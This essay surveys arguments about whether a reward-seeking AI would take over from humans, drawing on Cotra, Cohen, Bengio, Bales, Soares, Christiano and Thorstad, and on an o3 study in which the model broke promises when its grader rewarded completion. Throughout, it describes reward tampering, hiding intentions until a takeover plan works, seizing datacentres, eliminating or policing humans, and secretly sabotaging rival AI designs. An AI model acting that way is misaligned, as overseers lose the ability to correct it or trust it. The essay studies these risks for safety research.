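# Is there a range of capability in which a reward-seeking AI both needs and is able to disempower humans?

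## The question, and what is needed to follow it

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. Developers give a system a task, a grader gives its behavior a score, called the reward, and an algorithm adjusts the system to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Some researchers worry that a system trained this way could come to pursue the reward itself rather than what its developers meant it to measure. According to a common argument about AI takeover, a capable enough reward-seeking system would seize control from humans so that nobody could ever withhold its reward.

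A weak reward-seeking AI cannot seize control from humans, and a very powerful one may be able to keep its reward safe while leaving them alone. If takeover is ever the best way for such a system to get reward, it must be in some range of capability in between. Researchers disagree about whether that range exists and, if it does, whether it has an upper limit.

### Reward and the models that seek it

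The grader may be a person who rates an answer, a program that tests code, or a second AI model that has learned to predict human ratings. The training algorithm uses the score to make small changes to the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, but the model itself is not given the score. Carlsmith (2023) points out in *Scheming AIs* that an update can make high-scoring actions more likely without settling what goals, if any, form inside the model. If developers reward a model for collecting gold coins, it may end up pursuing coins, high scores, or something else that happened to go along with both.

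Holden Karnofsky's essay *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?*, on his blog Cold Takes, gives a simple reason to expect a model to pursue the score. Suppose a human judge rates a model's answers, and the judge is sometimes wrong. The model could learn to answer honestly and accurately, or it could learn to work out what the judge believes and give an answer the judge will think correct. The second rule earns the same ratings when the judge is right and higher ratings when the judge is wrong, so a long training run favours it. Carlsmith adds that training can remove goals that diverge from reward. If a model pursues curiosity, for example, developers can build situations in which curiosity scores badly and penalise it there. Neither argument proves that training produces a model that aims at reward, but Carlsmith thinks this is a natural starting hypothesis, which seems about right.

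In this literature, saying that an AI "aims" at something or "wants" it describes how the AI chooses its actions and doesn't imply that it feels anything. Karnofsky's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which aims at checkmate in the sense that it calculates where each move leads and picks the moves that fit a plan ending in checkmate. In the same sense, a reward-seeking model picks its actions to get a high score from whatever process grades it.

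Such models are no longer purely hypothetical. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. The definition excludes cheating out of mere habit. The companion post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), gives the example of a model that always marks difficult software tests to be skipped, without any reasoning about reward. In another example from the post, a user asks for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicates that a grader rewards even ones. The model reasons about the grader and returns 4, disregarding the user's request.

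A reward-seeking model and a model that does what its developers intend behave identically whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior, so most of the time nobody could tell them apart. To distinguish them, Højmark and colleagues took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model, saved during its reinforcement learning, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means while OpenAI's leadership prizes honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For the early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Both versions came from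 a training run without safety training, so these rates are a poor guide to how released products behave. But they are good evidence that further reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader.

The same test cannot tell a reward-seeking model from a schemer, and that distinction matters a great deal for takeover. Carlsmith explains it through employees. One engineer wants to make good widgets. Another simply wants good performance reviews. A third works just as hard for good reviews, but only to get a raise and buy a nicer house. A schemer resembles the engineer with an eye on the house, except that what it is saving up for is power: it behaves well in training as a means to power later on. (OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) uses the word more loosely, for any AI that pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing another agenda.)

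A successful takeover gives a schemer more or less what it wanted. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026), by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes the classic schemer as having motives that only control of the whole world's resources would fulfil. A reward-seeking model wants a high score, which humans can give it at little sacrifice to themselves. The main question about a schemer is whether it could take over, but with a reward-seeking model it is also fair to ask why it would try.

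The answer depends heavily on how far ahead the model looks. Training is divided into episodes, each a bounded stretch of activity, such as a single task, that receives one reward. Carlsmith defines the end of an episode as the point after which training no longer penalises a model for ignoring the consequences of its actions. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) treats an episode as the set of actions that share a reward, which can span many transcripts. A model might care only about reward for the present episode (on-episode reward), or it might care about reward over later episodes or indefinitely (beyond-episode reward). Carlsmith warns against conflating the two, because training directly pushes a model only towards on-episode reward.

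### Magma and Alex

Much of the later debate starts from a story in Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. In it, a fictional company, Magma, trains a single model, Alex, to do the work of a scientist who sits at a computer all day.

Alex first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do at their computers. Developers then train it with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, including mathematical puzzles, strategy games, software and business advice. People judge the results or rely on an automatic measure, such as a game score. Cotra calls this method human feedback on diverse tasks, and she chose it because it combines techniques that developers already used, at a larger scale.

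By the end of training, Alex can plan creatively towards distant goals. It also understands its own situation very well, including that it is a model in training and how the people who rate it think. These raters sometimes prefer a flattering answer to a true one, or miss a harm that shows up slowly. Alex therefore scores best by "playing the training game", Cotra's phrase for making its behaviour look as desirable as possible while knowingly disregarding the raters' intentions wherever these conflict with reward. The damage is modest while Alex stays in the lab, and employees, consultants and politicians do much the same to the people who judge them.

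Magma then deploys hundreds of thousands or millions of copies of Alex with access to the internet. The copies do research and development, and some of this work improves the chips and software they run on, so their numbers and abilities grow quickly. Magma continues to train Alex on the results, but its staff can no longer follow the work in detail. They judge it by crude signs, such as whether profits are rising and whether people seem better off. Cotra likens them to someone from 1700 trying to follow a sped-up film of everything that has happened since. She argues that, in these conditions, Alex would get the most reward by seizing permanent control.

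Cotra's scenario depends on three assumptions. The "racing forward" assumption is that AI companies train the most powerful models they can and do not pause before those models could defeat all of humanity. The "HFDT scales far" assumption is that her training method, human feedback on diverse tasks (HFDT), is enough to produce such models, given larger networks and harder tasks. The "naive safety effort" assumption is that Magma works hard to make Alex behave well in everyday situations but takes only the most basic and obvious steps against takeover. Cotra finds the scaling assumption plausible enough to examine closely. She adopts the other two, without claiming that they are true, to find out what would happen if nobody took special precautions. Given all three, she concludes that takeover is more likely than not.

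The "racing forward" assumption stipulates that Alex will at some point be able to defeat humanity, so anyone who doubts that models will become that capable, or that companies will let them, is disputing a premise rather than the argument. Under the "naive safety effort" assumption, Magma makes no bargain with Alex and builds no special defences, and if it catches a failed attempt to seize control, it responds with a large negative reward. The assumptions leave open whether Alex, once it could win, would get more reward by fighting than by some quieter route.

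Magma trains Alex to maximise reward up to the end of the current episode, but takeover is attractive partly because Alex could then force its rewards to stay high indefinitely. Carlsmith complains that the essay doesn't distinguish clearly enough between these two time horizons.

### When takeover would be the best option

The philosopher Adam Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the case for disempowerment through AI power over humans depends on capabilities that are "neither too strong nor too weak". For a reward-seeking model, it helps to split this requirement into two conditions.

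Takeover is feasible when an attempt has a good enough chance of success, given what the model would lose by failing. A model that already receives plenty of reward, and that expects its developers to retrain it or shut it down if it fails, needs better odds than one with little to lose. Besides the model's intelligence, feasibility depends on factors such as how many copies are running, what they can access, whether they would act together and how well people guard the important systems. It also depends on the length of the episode. Redwood Research notes that a model that gets its reward after building one training environment is unlikely to disempower humans irreversibly before the reward arrives. A model that treats its whole deployment as a single episode has far more time to act.

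The other condition is that takeover is necessary, meaning that no option that leaves humans in power gives the model as much reward. Even if humans gave reward generously, takeover could still be the better option for the model if there were some interference risk, which is the chance that humans would later reduce or end the reward. Redwood Research accepts that what reward-seeking models seek most is often compatible with humans staying in power, but also that takeover may at some point become the most reliable way for a sufficiently capable model to get it, even when humans could easily provide it.

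Either condition can hold without the other. If developers give a model very little reward, it may have strong reason to disempower them but no way to do so. A model that could defeat humanity may already have all the reward it can get, and so have no need to disempower anyone.

Overpowering the model's overseers is different from disempowering humanity. The overseers are the people who can grade, correct, retrain or shut down the model; in the story, they are some of the staff of one company. Disempowering humanity means permanently removing the ability of humans in general to control the AI or to shape events against it. Cotra's examples of using force to maximise reward start with the overseers. Alex might seize the datacentre that stores its scores and edit them, or take hostage the people who enter them. Neither act disempowers humanity, but other humans would try to retake the datacentre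 or free the hostages, and Alex would have to stop them. Much of the disagreement about the range is over whether stopping them requires power over everyone or only a very well defended building.

Bales distinguishes three kinds of disempowerment. AI systems might dominate people by holding illegitimate power over them, incapacitate people by leaving them unable to build decent lives, or disenfranchise humanity, so that humans as a species lose their influence over the decisions that shape civilisation. Disenfranchisement is the closest of these to what the takeover argument predicts. Bales also argues that humans do not automatically lose abilities when AI systems gain them. For example, someone who cures cancer gains wealth and options, and so do the patients.

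A reward-seeking model that weighs up its position has broadly three options. One is to cooperate, which means earning reward through the process humans set up and leaving them in charge of it. A cooperating model can still be dishonest. Alex's flattery in the lab counts as cooperation because Magma can still give it a low score and retrain Alex.

The model could instead secure high reward while leaving humanity in power. It might alter the recorded score, or gain enough influence over its graders that they keep the scores high. Cotra's list of ways Alex could get reward after deployment includes changing records, and editing the reward directly and preventing anyone from overwriting it later. Preventing overwriting is a borderline case, because it might take a little concealment or a great deal of force.

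The remaining option is a takeover attempt, an effort by AI systems to disempower humanity, which may succeed or fail.

The lower edge of the range is the capability level at which a takeover attempt first becomes the best of these options for a reward-seeking model. It can be well above the level at which an attempt would probably succeed, since a model with decent odds may still do better by cooperating. The upper edge is the level at which a takeover attempt stops being the best option, because the model can now make its reward just as safe with humans still in power. There may be no upper edge if humans always pose some risk of interference that a powerful model could remove with little effort. There may be no range at all if every model strong enough to defeat humanity can already protect its reward without taking over. Even if both edges exist, the upper one doesn't help any humans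 whom a model inside the range has already disempowered.

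## The view that the incentive appears once takeover is feasible and then remains

Some researchers think the range has a lower limit but no upper limit. On their view, a reward-seeking model accepts human control only while a takeover attempt would probably fail. Once its odds of success are good enough, takeover becomes its best option, and more capability makes takeover easier. Humans who keep any power might one day interfere with the reward, so the model never has a reason to leave them alone, however strong it becomes.

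### Cotra's three steps

Cotra argues for this in three steps:

1. If Alex secured permanent control over its own incoming rewards, it could give itself the maximum possible reward.
2. If humans kept ultimate control over the rewards, Alex could not get the maximum all the time.
3. As the copies of Alex become more capable relative to human civilisation, seizing control gets easier. At some point an attempt offers more expected reward than carrying on doing roughly what humans want.

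Step 1 is close to true by definition, since whoever controls a score can set it as high as it goes. But it covers only the score, and Alex might be able to control its score while humans still run the world. Permanence also matters only to a model that cares about reward far into the future.

The claim that takeover is necessary depends on step 2. If humans could always give Alex the maximum reward, it would have nothing to gain by fighting them. Cotra gives two reasons why they couldn't. First, training rewards better behaviour more than worse, so if Alex always got the maximum, nothing would push it to improve. Second, people would sometimes give it less than the maximum by mistake.

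The point about training holds only while developers want to keep improving a model through its rewards. Magma does, since it keeps training Alex after deployment. Another developer might stop training a finished model, or find ways to make compliance rewarding. Human error is harder to eliminate. A company that sincerely promised full reward forever could still have a server failure or go bankrupt. But errors may be rare, and if they deprive Alex of 1% of its possible reward, it can gain at most that 1% by ending them.

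Step 2 also doesn't establish the conclusion, because an AI could overpower its overseers without disempowering humanity. Cotra expects other people to intervene, and she says Alex's best strategy includes defending itself "against humans trying to reassert control over it, including by eliminating them". But step 3 compares seizing control only with continuing under human control. It omits the option of secretly tampering with the score while humans stay in power, which might be better for Alex than either.

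Step 3 sets the lower edge of the range. Suppose complying earns Alex 95% of the maximum reward and a failed takeover attempt earns it nothing. An attempt then has a higher expected reward than complying only if its chance of success is above 95%. If that chance keeps rising towards certainty, it will eventually pass this threshold, or any other below 100%. It might not keep rising, for instance if other powerful AI systems guard humans. The threshold could also rise, because a more capable Alex gets better at pleasing its graders.

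Developers can make an attempt look riskier by staging fake opportunities to misbehave and punishing a model that takes them, because the model then has to consider whether each opening is real. Cotra expects Alex to learn to recognise openings that no human could have staged, such as a software flaw that it can see only because it understands computer hardware better than Magma's engineers do. She also doesn't think punishing failed attempts would remove the incentive, because it would mainly teach Alex to wait for a better opportunity. Only people who still control the rewards can impose a penalty, so Alex would avoid punishment if it took control before anybody could tell what it was planning.

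### The box and the camera

Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, study an idealised agent that has to learn its goal from what it observes. If people send the agent a large reward to show that something pleased them, it has to work out what that was. It may conclude that the sending of the reward itself pleased them, and no observation can prove this conclusion wrong.

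Cohen and Hutter explain why with a thought experiment in The Conversation's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*. A magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 to report how good the world is. A camera points at the box, and the agent's reward is the number the camera sees. So far, the two numbers have always matched, so either could explain the agent's past rewards. If reward depends on the number on the box, the agent should improve the world, but if it depends on the number the camera sees, the agent need only make the camera see a 1.

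A rational agent would test these explanations if it could do so without risking much reward. It could slip a piece of paper with a different number between the box and the camera. It would be certain to receive the number on the paper, because all its evidence about reward arrives through the camera. This would rule out the explanation that reward is the number on the box, and the agent would then work to maximise the number the camera records.

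Showing the camera a sheet of paper with a 1 on it gives the agent a perfect score and harms no one. The danger comes from keeping the score there. Cohen and Hutter argue that the agent would always keep trying to raise the probability that the camera sees a 1 forever. Asteroids, cosmic rays or "meddling humans" could damage the camera, and the agent can always use more energy to make such damage less likely. It would therefore compete with humans for all the usable energy on Earth to build a fortress around the camera. On this argument, if the agent can gain that much power and advanced agents beat humans in head-to-head contests, it would leave humans no energy to live on.

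This is the clearest argument for a range with no upper edge. People use energy that could protect the camera, so an agent would still want that energy even if it were too strong for any human attack to succeed. If it found energy elsewhere in the solar system, it would want that as well as Earth's. The argument is weaker for an agent that isn't a perfect maximiser, because once the fortress has ten thousand layers of wall, another layer may reduce the risk by too little for such an agent to act on.

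Cohen and colleagues make six assumptions:

- A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about its unknown environment at least as well as a human does.
- When it is uncertain, it probably understands the costs and benefits of learning more, and acts rationally on that understanding.
- It is unlikely to have a strong built-in bias against the hypothesis that its goal is the physical signal, and in favour of the goal that people meant it to learn.
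- It can run an experiment to tell these hypotheses apart, and the experiment costs little.
- If no theoretical argument rules out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
- A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a less capable one in a game, if winning is possible.

The most active dispute is over whether an agent would form hypotheses about the source of its reward at all. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss the objection that training could produce competing habits without making reward a goal. They reply that a highly capable system would still be able to plan, and that a planner would see that power is useful.

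Whether the assumptions about bias and experiments hold depends heavily on the agent's circumstances. An agent that has only played chess can explain its rewards by the games it wins, without reference to the computer that runs them. An agent that does business in the real world has no such simple explanation. For a myopic agent, which cares only about reward in the near future, even a short experiment takes up a large share of the time it cares about. Myopia is therefore one of the remedies that Cohen and colleagues consider, along with training agents to imitate humans. In *The loss of control of AI*, Cohen (2026) argues that such remedies seem unavoidably to make a system less capable, which gives competing developers a reason to skip them.

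These disputes matter much less for a model that already seeks reward, because the disputed assumptions serve to show that an agent would come to pursue the reward signal. The assumptions about what an advanced agent can achieve, and whom it can beat, imply that takeover is feasible, but none of the six assumptions implies that it is necessary. Its necessity depends on either the argument about energy and meddling humans or Cohen's explicit premise that complete control over reward "requires blocking human control". That premise is true of complete control, but nearly complete control might not require blocking human control.

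### Waiting for a workable plan

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) compares a reward-trained AI to a bear. A trainer can teach a cub to do tricks by rewarding it with fish. Once the cub is an adult grizzly and understands its own strength, it can take the fish and no longer has a reason to do the tricks.

An AI's reward is a number in a computer's memory. That computer is part of the world in which a general-purpose agent acts, although the theory of reinforcement learning places the source of reward outside the agent's environment, where the agent cannot touch it. An agent that understands this might notice that each of its past successes ended with a high value in the same memory location. It could then get the maximum reward at every moment by overwriting that value, even when it fails to do what people ask. Bengio and colleagues rely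 on the 2022 paper for the result that, under mild assumptions, such tampering is the best policy for long-term expected reward. Michael Cohen co-wrote both papers, so they shouldn't count as two independent arguments.

If the operators noticed the tampering, they could end it or switch off the computer. An agent that values the sum of all its future rewards would then lose almost everything. Bengio and colleagues infer that it would wait until it had a workable takeover plan, hiding its intentions and acquiring power in the meantime. After the takeover, it would still have to stop people from switching it off and keep its computer supplied with electricity and spare parts, which might require controlling much of human society and its infrastructure. The reward available after takeover could be so large that, until then, the agent would pursue reward only to avoid suspicion.

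An agent that waits like this behaves almost exactly like a schemer. Its need for electricity and spare parts also raises the lower end of the capability range, because an agent that depends on human workers for these needs to keep those workers.

The case for waiting assumes that the agent gives great weight to the distant future. Bengio and colleagues note that standard training may discount later rewards. An agent that discounted them heavily would not find years of preparation worthwhile. Their argument also assumes that the risk of discovery is high enough to justify a takeover. If the agent could overwrite its recorded reward while keeping everything that people see looking normal, people would have no reason to switch it off.

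### High benefits and low costs

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung make a more general case about AI systems that are better than humans at virtually every kind of intellectual work and have goals that their designers did not intend. They argue that disempowering humanity would be easy for a sufficiently superior system and would bring it very high benefits.

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin objects that extreme power should be compared with moderate power. He argues that extreme power generally serves a goal no better and that getting it has downsides of its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reply that even slightly reducing the chance of someone changing the system's goals or destroying it would be very useful, and that the downsides need not be large. They add that developers have strong incentives to build systems with open-ended goals. A model that wants a high score on its current task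 is like a person who wants to have fun tonight and does not need to rule the world, whereas a model that wants as much reward as possible forever can always use more power, like a person who wants to maximise pleasure with no limit of time or place.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also argue that a system might seek power even when it has a better way to reach its goal. Drinking water may be the most important thing people do to stay alive, but they also look after their health in other ways. Similarly, a system that can do many things at once might both alter its score and disempower humanity. This argument holds only if the extra measure doesn't undermine the first one. Jogging doesn't make water less effective, but a failed takeover attempt could lead humans to examine a score they would otherwise never have checked.

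Their argument stipulates that the system is able to dominate humanity, and they claim only that this ability is credible given current research. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, gives some formal support to the idea that the incentive becomes clearer as takeover becomes more feasible. Tarsney models agents that maximise expected utility and whose final goals are unknown. In many situations, nobody can rank such an agent's options by how much power they bring, so the general usefulness of power is a poor guide to what the agent will do. It is a better guide when the agent has a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This fits the idea that the capability range has a lower edge, but it doesn't settle whether there is an upper one. We know a reward-seeking model's final goal, and the disagreement is over whether it needs near-absolute power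 to achieve it.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove that, under certain conditions, an agent becomes dangerous at some level of capability and stays dangerous as it becomes more capable. Their agent maximises a fixed objective that scores only outcomes, not how the agent brings them about. They call its performance catastrophic when its value to the designers falls below a safety threshold, set no higher than the value of running a useless, untrained agent. Under the theorem's conditions, a capable enough agent brings about catastrophe unless its designers supply an impractically large amount of information about what they want, while simple or random behaviour is safe. For example, an untrained robot just falls over, but a superintelligent robot with a random objective might rearrange the world beyond recognition.

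The theorem is relevant to a model that could get full reward with or without humans in power, although it is not specifically about reward tampering and a catastrophe in its sense need not involve takeover. When several outcomes score equally well, the agent in the theorem picks whichever comes first on a fixed list, so it has no tendency to leave humans alone or otherwise keep things as they are. A real model might instead choose whatever takes the least effort, which would usually be better for humans.

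### Small risks over a long time

All of these arguments that an AI would take over to protect its reward depend on the premise that even a small remaining risk of interference is worth removing. The human errors in Cotra's argument could be rare, and meddling humans might be no more dangerous to a well-built fortress than cosmic rays. Even the argument about competition for energy depends on this premise, since the agent wants the energy only to make its reward a little safer.

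The premise is most convincing for a model that cares about reward indefinitely. Suppose it has protected its reward so well that humans have only a 0.1% chance of ending it each year. Over 1,000 years, they would have about a 63% chance of ending it. A takeover attempt with a 5% chance of failure looks attractive by comparison, because the model runs that risk only once.

But removing a small risk makes sense only if the model would lose less by removing it than by accepting it. Greater capability makes a takeover attempt less likely to fail, but it should also make humans less able to interfere. The range has no upper limit only if the model, however capable it becomes, would lose more by leaving humans in power than by fighting them. None of these researchers shows this for a model with a good way to protect its reward quietly. For a model that cares only about a task lasting one week,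 the same yearly risk amounts to about 0.002% over that week, so even a takeover attempt with a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing would be riskier than leaving humans in power.

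## The view that the range is narrow or does not exist

Greater capability makes it easier for an AI to overpower humans, but it may also give the AI less reason to do so. Bales develops this idea in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (working paper, 2024; *Philosophical Quarterly*, 2025). He considers any AI system that chooses its actions to promote some goal, not just those that seek reward. He assumes for the sake of argument that such systems will gain a great deal of power and won't care about human flourishing, and asks whether humans would then lose power.

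### Labour and threat

Bales finds two reasons for an AI to want power over people, meaning the ability to make them do things they otherwise wouldn't. The AI could use their labour to carry out plans in the physical world, and people who are free to act might shut it down or build a competing system.

Both reasons weaken as AI improves. An AI that does every job better than any person gains little by commanding human workers. It also gains little by suppressing human attempts to switch it off if those attempts have no real chance of working. A weak AI, however, can't get power over people. The argument for disempowerment therefore requires capabilities between these extremes, which Bales calls the "Goldilocks zone".

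An AI inside the zone can dominate humans and would gain something from their obedience. Bales notes that it might still do better by trading with them, so the range in which takeover is its best option could be narrower than the zone.

An AI above the zone is not necessarily safe either. Bales points out in a footnote that an AI with no use for humans has also lost one incentive not to harm them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives an example in *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023). He notes that the number of horses fell dramatically after the invention of the car, and that the remaining ones are around because some people enjoy having them.

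### Whether AI would pass through the zone

The argument for expecting trouble is that AI capabilities will probably grow fairly continuously, so AI would at some point be strong enough to disempower humans but not yet so strong that it has no reason to. The opposing argument is that any system able to exert substantial power over humans might already be so capable that it has little to gain from their labour and little to fear from their anger, in which case the range would not exist. Bales doesn't choose between these arguments. He lists the existence of the range among ten claims that matter to the case for radical disempowerment, and he thinks the existing arguments for such claims are speculative.

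Gradual progress takes AI through every level of capability between weak and very strong, but there may be no level at which an AI can disempower humans and still has a reason to.

However, humans should still be dangerous to an AI when it first becomes able to disempower them. An AI that can only just overpower humans is one that they can very nearly defeat, and people who can very nearly defeat an AI can presumably do it a lot of damage. For the range to be empty, something has to prevent this. AI might skip the whole range between one training run and the next. Holding out against humans might be much easier than conquering them, in which case an AI would be secure long before it could disempower anybody. Or humans might be able to hurt the AI but have no wish to, as many countries live peacefully beside neighbours who could do them great harm.

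The Effective Altruism Forum essay *What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* argues that a misaligned AI would probably cooperate with humans, avoid them or ignore them, because species and groups of people with conflicting goals have frequently settled into arrangements short of catastrophe. History supports this only moderately, because stronger groups have also taken land and independence from weaker ones many times.

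Bales adds that humans' loss of power might be temporary. A system inside the zone could take power over humans, go on improving, and leave them alone once they no longer posed a threat or offered anything useful. Since disempowering humanity means removing its control permanently, a system that gave power back would not have disempowered humanity. But it's hard to see why humans should count on this. People who had lived under an AI's control would have more reason to build a rival to it. If the AI had become too strong to care about that, it could also keep them under control with almost no effort, and whether it let them go would depend on very small considerations.

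A system that expected to grow much stronger might also avoid fighting humans and wait until they no longer mattered. But AI systems have mostly become stronger when developers trained a new model, and a new model may have different goals from the old one. A model in this range therefore can't assume that it will be the one that grows past it.

Abilities may also develop unevenly. Bales notes that systems which seem superhuman can fail in ways that no human would, and that an AI could be strong in the abilities that matter for seizing power but weak in others. An AI that was brilliant at hacking and persuasion but had no robots would need people to run power stations and chip factories, so their labour would stay valuable well after the AI became able to disempower humans. Uneven development would therefore widen the range, and it seems more realistic than every ability improving in step.

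There will likely be many AI systems at different levels of capability, and with enough of them, some will probably be in the range even if others are below or above it. Those systems still might not disempower anyone, because the most capable systems might decide what happens to humans, or the ones in the range might prefer AI workers to human ones. On the other hand, Bales describes how several systems with modest goals could sign a binding contract to seize control together and use it for all their goals. If seizing control were easy enough, this could be the simplest way for each system to get the little it wants. Bales thinks the idea relies on strong assumptions about how well AI systems can coordinate. Those assumptions look less strong for thousands of copies of one model, like Cotra's Alex, than for unrelated systems.

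### A rival built by humans

The range has an upper limit only if humans eventually stop being a threat to the AI. Soares objects that people who have just built one superintelligence could build another, which could be a serious problem for the first even if the people themselves stood no chance against it. He thinks killing everyone would be easier than securing all the AI's infrastructure against an unknown future rival, and much easier than monitoring people who were doing their best to avoid detection.

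The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on Soares's essay that a very powerful AI would need only a negligible share of its resources to guard against humans. He estimates that even a moderately advanced civilisation could spend much less than a trillionth of its resources on this and face much less than a one-in-a-billion chance of serious inconvenience from humanity. He thinks the motive to kill is strongest for weaker AI systems, which might have no gentler way to stop humans from being a threat, or might carry out threats to make humans back down. Another commenter suggested that several superintelligent AI police for every human would use little energy compared with what keeps the human alive.

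These numbers are guesses, though it seems right that guarding against humans takes a smaller share of an AI's resources as the AI gets stronger. But they bear much more on whether an AI would kill people than on whether it would leave them in power. People who are each watched by several AI police, and who can never build a machine to challenge the AI in charge, have lost the ability to shape events against it. If policing takes so few resources, a powerful AI has more reason to do it. A sufficiently capable AI might therefore lose its motive to kill humans but still have a motive to control them.

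Bales imagines a milder form of control, in which an AI might only need to restrict access to a few dangerous technologies to remove the human threat, much as governments already do. Ordinary life could continue almost unchanged. But if advanced AI was one of those technologies, and the AI enforced the ban permanently and nobody could overrule it, humanity would have lost control of its most important remaining decision.

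The range has an upper edge only if the AI also has no need to fear a rival. It might have such a long head start that nothing humans built could catch up. Or humans might rely on it to help design the next system, and it could secretly make that system harmless to it. The head start is the weaker protection, because a newer AI built with better methods could overtake an older one that had stopped improving. Secret sabotage would work only as long as nobody checked the design by other means.

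### Harm from taking resources

Even an AI with no interest in controlling people might take the resources they need to live. Bales argues that a system with large enough ambitions could acquire land, energy and factories until humans had too little left to build decent lives, and that this does not depend on a Goldilocks zone. It could happen even if humans posed no threat to the AI and offered it no opportunity. An AI above the zone's upper edge could therefore still do enormous harm.

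Soares gives an extreme case in which an AI surrounds the sun with equipment to collect its energy. The Earth would then freeze, whether or not the AI had any use for what was on it. An AI that was completely indifferent to humans could take the energy in both the sun and living things, provided that each yielded more energy than was needed to collect it.

Christiano considers it more plausible that the by-products of very rapid industrial growth would ruin the climate. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025) also lists industrial expansion among the main reasons people might die, alongside killing that helps AI systems gain or keep power. Christiano nonetheless thinks an AI would give up very little by sparing humans. He guesses that keeping the Earth liveable would delay an AI's expansion by closer to a month than a year, and that killing everyone would increase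 its resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. Even a tiny preference for or against human survival would outweigh so small a gain.

The exception is a conflict between AI systems. A few days' delay barely changes what AI systems as a whole can eventually obtain, but it could make one of them lose a war against another. Christiano thinks such a conflict is the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. An AI far more capable than humans could therefore behave like one inside the range if it had an equally strong opponent, because being generous to humans could make it lose.

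Bales describes a future in which humans keep most of the Earth's resources while AI systems build a civilisation across the rest of the galaxy. This might happen because the AI systems had some minimal concern for people, or because humans had weapons so destructive that attacking the Earth wasn't worth the risk. Humans would have no say in most of what civilisation did, but they could still run a flourishing society of their own. Bales leaves it somewhat open whether to call that disempowerment.

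Taking resources could also revive the motive for takeover. People who were content to ignore an AI would try to stop it once the oceans began to heat up, and the AI would then have a reason to subdue them. If it were capable enough, it could ignore even their resistance, but people would be no better off.

### From useful power to a takeover attempt

A further objection applies at every level of capability. Even if power over humans would be useful to an AI, it doesn't follow that the AI would go after it. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that are easy to run together:

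- Power would make a wide range of agents more likely to achieve their goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it to a degree that would, if they succeeded, permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

The argument for takeover depends on the last of these, and Thorstad thinks its defenders mostly support the first. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. An AI with several goals might likewise find power useful and still refuse to disempower humanity to get it.

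One response is that AI systems will have the wrong goals. Thorstad replies that some misalignment would be unsurprising but isn't enough, since even an AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would count as misaligned. The argument works only if AI systems give human disempowerment far too little weight, or want something else so much that it outweighs this concern. Thorstad doubts that training errors would be that large in systems that understand morality as well as language models do. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster, and it refused for sensible moral reasons.

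This isn't much evidence about what a model wants, because a model that cared only about its score would also know that graders prefer the decent answer, and would give it. The late version of o3 that Højmark and colleagues tested could presumably tell that it was breaking a promise, but it usually did so anyway when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion.

Thorstad is more persuasive about attempts to prove that AI systems will seek power. The best known is by Alexander Turner and colleagues, who showed in 2021 that, in a certain sense, most possible reward functions favour keeping options open. In Thorstad's illustration, an agent can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It values shutdown at 3, the best state in the left room at 2 and the best state in the right room at 1, so it shuts itself down. Shuffling these values among the states produces many agents that enter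 a room instead, because the rooms contain more states. Turner and colleagues conclude that agents will tend to avoid shutdown, and conjecture that agents will gather resources at others' expense.

Thorstad objects that the agent acts on the values it has, and that counting shuffled versions of them doesn't show how likely training was to produce those versions. He also imagines replacing shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent only counts sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there. A sophisticated agent would presumably notice that these states are all much alike and not care how many there were. But then we shouldn't have concluded much from the number of states outside shutdown either.

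The best reply to Thorstad drops the claim that power is attractive in general and considers only cases where takeover is easy. Tarsney also finds the usefulness of power most predictive in these cases, except for agents that already have very good prospects without power or would lose a lot by seeking it. Carlsmith's *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking* (2024) argues that if an AI could take over by many different routes with almost no risk of failure, a very weak motive would be enough. Carlsmith recalls the philosopher Nick Bostrom's example of an AI with the task of making at least one paperclip, which takes over the world to check and recheck that it has made one. The AI could also find a route that didn't violate whatever scruples it had. When takeover is harder, the AI has to weigh how bad failure would be and how good its best peaceful alternative is, and Carlsmith doesn't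 think there is a clean argument for expecting it to try.

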